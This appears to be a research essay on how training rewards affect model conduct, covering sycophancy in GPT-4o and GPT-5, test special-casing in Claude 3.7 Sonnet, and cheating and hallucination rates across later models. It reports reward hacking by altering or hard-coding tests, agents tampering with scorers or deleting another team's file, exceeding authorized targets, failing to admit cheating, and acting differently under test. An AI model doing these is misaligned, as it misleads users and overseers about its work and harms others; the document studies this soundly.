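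The source of the coldness is less clear. A reward that penalizes flattery could easily penalize some harmless warmth too, especially if the judge treats praise and emotional validation as signs of sycophancy. More training on tasks with checkable answers could also have made GPT-5's replies terser. Or GPT-5 may have seemed cold only in comparison with GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached. People who missed the old model had more reason to complain than people who didn't notice a change.

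OpenAI's claim that it made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic would be important if true, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured downsides of warmth. Both results could be right, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not penalize sycophancy in their training. But OpenAI did not explain how it trained GPT-5.1 to be warmer.

### Special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes passed software tests without solving the problem, either by writing code that returned the expected values or by changing the tests. Programmers complained about this. Anthropic had described the behavior in the model's system card and attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

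In May, Anthropic reported that this kind of hard-coding had fallen by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4 across its reward-hacking evaluations. Simple instructions not to cheat reduced it much further in both new models, but had often failed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better instruction-following may therefore explain part of the improvement.

This is the best counterpart to the GPT-4o case because Anthropic itself traced a character flaw to a verifiable reward. The obvious remedy is a better check, which doesn't require more preference training. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison showing how much of the fall came from better checks, other changes to the rewards or a different base model.

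### Guessing and cheating in late 2026

The newest models show how differently two forms of honesty can develop. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures guessing with a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

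The formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Its value on PersonQA is 30% for o1 and 80% for o3.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was using.

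| Model | Hallucination rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 8.0–19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 8.0–19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |

The figures for the two GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the company measured the 50% for Opus 5.5 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

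GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least of these models but guesses most, while the Gemini 4 models guess far less but cheat more often. This suggests that honesty is not a single disposition that training turns up or down, because then the models that guess least should also cheat least. The pattern agrees with Jagadeesh and colleagues' finding that a model's results on different tests of conduct are only weakly correlated.

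The table doesn't show that reducing cheating causes guessing, or the reverse. It covers only three developers, and models from the same developer are probably similar in many ways. Small differences in cheating also mean little. A model that always cheated on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others would score 4%, almost exactly what the two Claude models scored. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

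A developer could produce either profile without changing the ratio of verifiable to preference rewards, by improving the checks on agentic tasks or by penalizing wrong answers to factual questions.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can still answer more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones to get a net score, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combined with the models' hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, against about 65% and 17% for Opus 5.5. Opus therefore gives more right answers than Carbon but also more wrong ones, much as o3 did compared with o1.

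These profiles also change quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models led its ranking because they rarely hallucinated, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they were accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic got similar results when they tested each other's models that year. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* says that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% at the time, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Google has the two lowest rates in the table. Google didn't disclose how it trained Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders can't compare the training methods.

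OpenAI's models improved on both kinds of honesty in a single release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rise in accuracy shows that the newer model wasn't just refusing more questions of every kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so we don't know how much any one reward contributed.

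Cheating and admitting to it also seem to be separate traits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on cybersecurity tasks and asked them afterwards about prohibited actions. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, because they often described what they had done as allowed. A model that rarely cheats may therefore not admit it when it does.

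### What else changes between releases

The institute believes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how often models cheat, and that capability alone doesn't explain it, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. That is plausible, but a difference between two released models can also have many other causes:

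- **System prompts.** OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy overnight by changing its instructions, before it replaced the model. In an experiment by Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, stricter instructions cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, though four models cheated more under some of them. Two companies' products could differ this much with identical training.
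- **Model size.** The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48% of PersonQA questions, against 33% for o3. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world.
- **SFT data.** Models can inherit habits from whichever model wrote their examples, and developers may use similar examples. Paper Notes' *Same Voice, Different Lab* summarizes a study that ranked personality traits in models from several companies. The rankings for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean an identical order. Similar data could produce this, but so could similar rewards.
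- **Routing.** ChatGPT sends some GPT-5 requests to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. The router failed for part of launch day, so some of the first complaints may concern which model answered and not how OpenAI had trained it.
- **Changed tests.** In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions from AA-Omniscience that most models could answer, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-6 Astra's 51% comes from the old version and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% from the new one, so the figures don't show that the newer model guesses more.
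- **Test conditions.** The GPT and Claude models in the table ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort. Anthropic also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and that differences between models may partly reflect which setups the testers happened to find.

Differences between releases can also be due to chance. AISI measured cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% in three successive OpenAI models, with 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These differences are too small to establish that the models improved and then got worse. If the models were equally likely to cheat and the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between 14.1% and 11.4% would still appear about a fifth of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 2,400 runs per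 model, and more if runs on the same task tend to have the same result.

### What developers would have to publish

To show that a reward changed a model's character, a developer would have to hold the rest of the recipe still. OpenAI is better placed to do this than its two accounts of GPT-4o might suggest. It says that it normally tests adjustments to training independently before combining them, so it may already have had versions of GPT-4o with only some of the April changes. Five models, all with the same system prompt, would answer most of the open questions:

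| Version | Thumbs reward | Other April changes | Influence of the primary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | No | No | Original |
| Thumbs only | Yes | No | Reduced |
| Other changes only | No | Yes | As in that training run |
| Full update | Yes | Yes | Reduced |
| Rebalanced update | Yes | Yes | Restored to its original level |

If the thumbs-only version was about as sycophantic as the full update, the new reward would be the main cause. If neither partial version was much more sycophantic than the previous model, the changes must have worked together, as OpenAI suspects. The last version would test the balance between the rewards by restoring the primary reward's influence. If that removed the sycophancy, OpenAI could keep the thumbs reward and adjust its weight. If the sycophancy remained, OpenAI would need to correct or remove the thumbs data.

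This many training runs may cost too much for an ordinary release, but a developer could still publish the number of prompts and training steps under each kind of reward, the weights of the signals, and how many groups of responses gave a training signal. It could also report scores for sycophancy, abstention and cheating after SFT and after each later stage, as researchers have done for Olmo 3. Those scores wouldn't separate the effect of a reward from the effect of its prompts, but they would show whether the change came before or after reinforcement learning began.

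Developers should report the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately, because a single hallucination rate hides the tradeoff between right and wrong answers. A sycophancy score needs a baseline and a measure of unwarranted disagreement, since a model could lower its score by contradicting everyone. When a test changes, the developer should run the previous model on the new version of the test with the same system prompt and effort setting. Outside testers can do this too, but only while the developer keeps the old model available.
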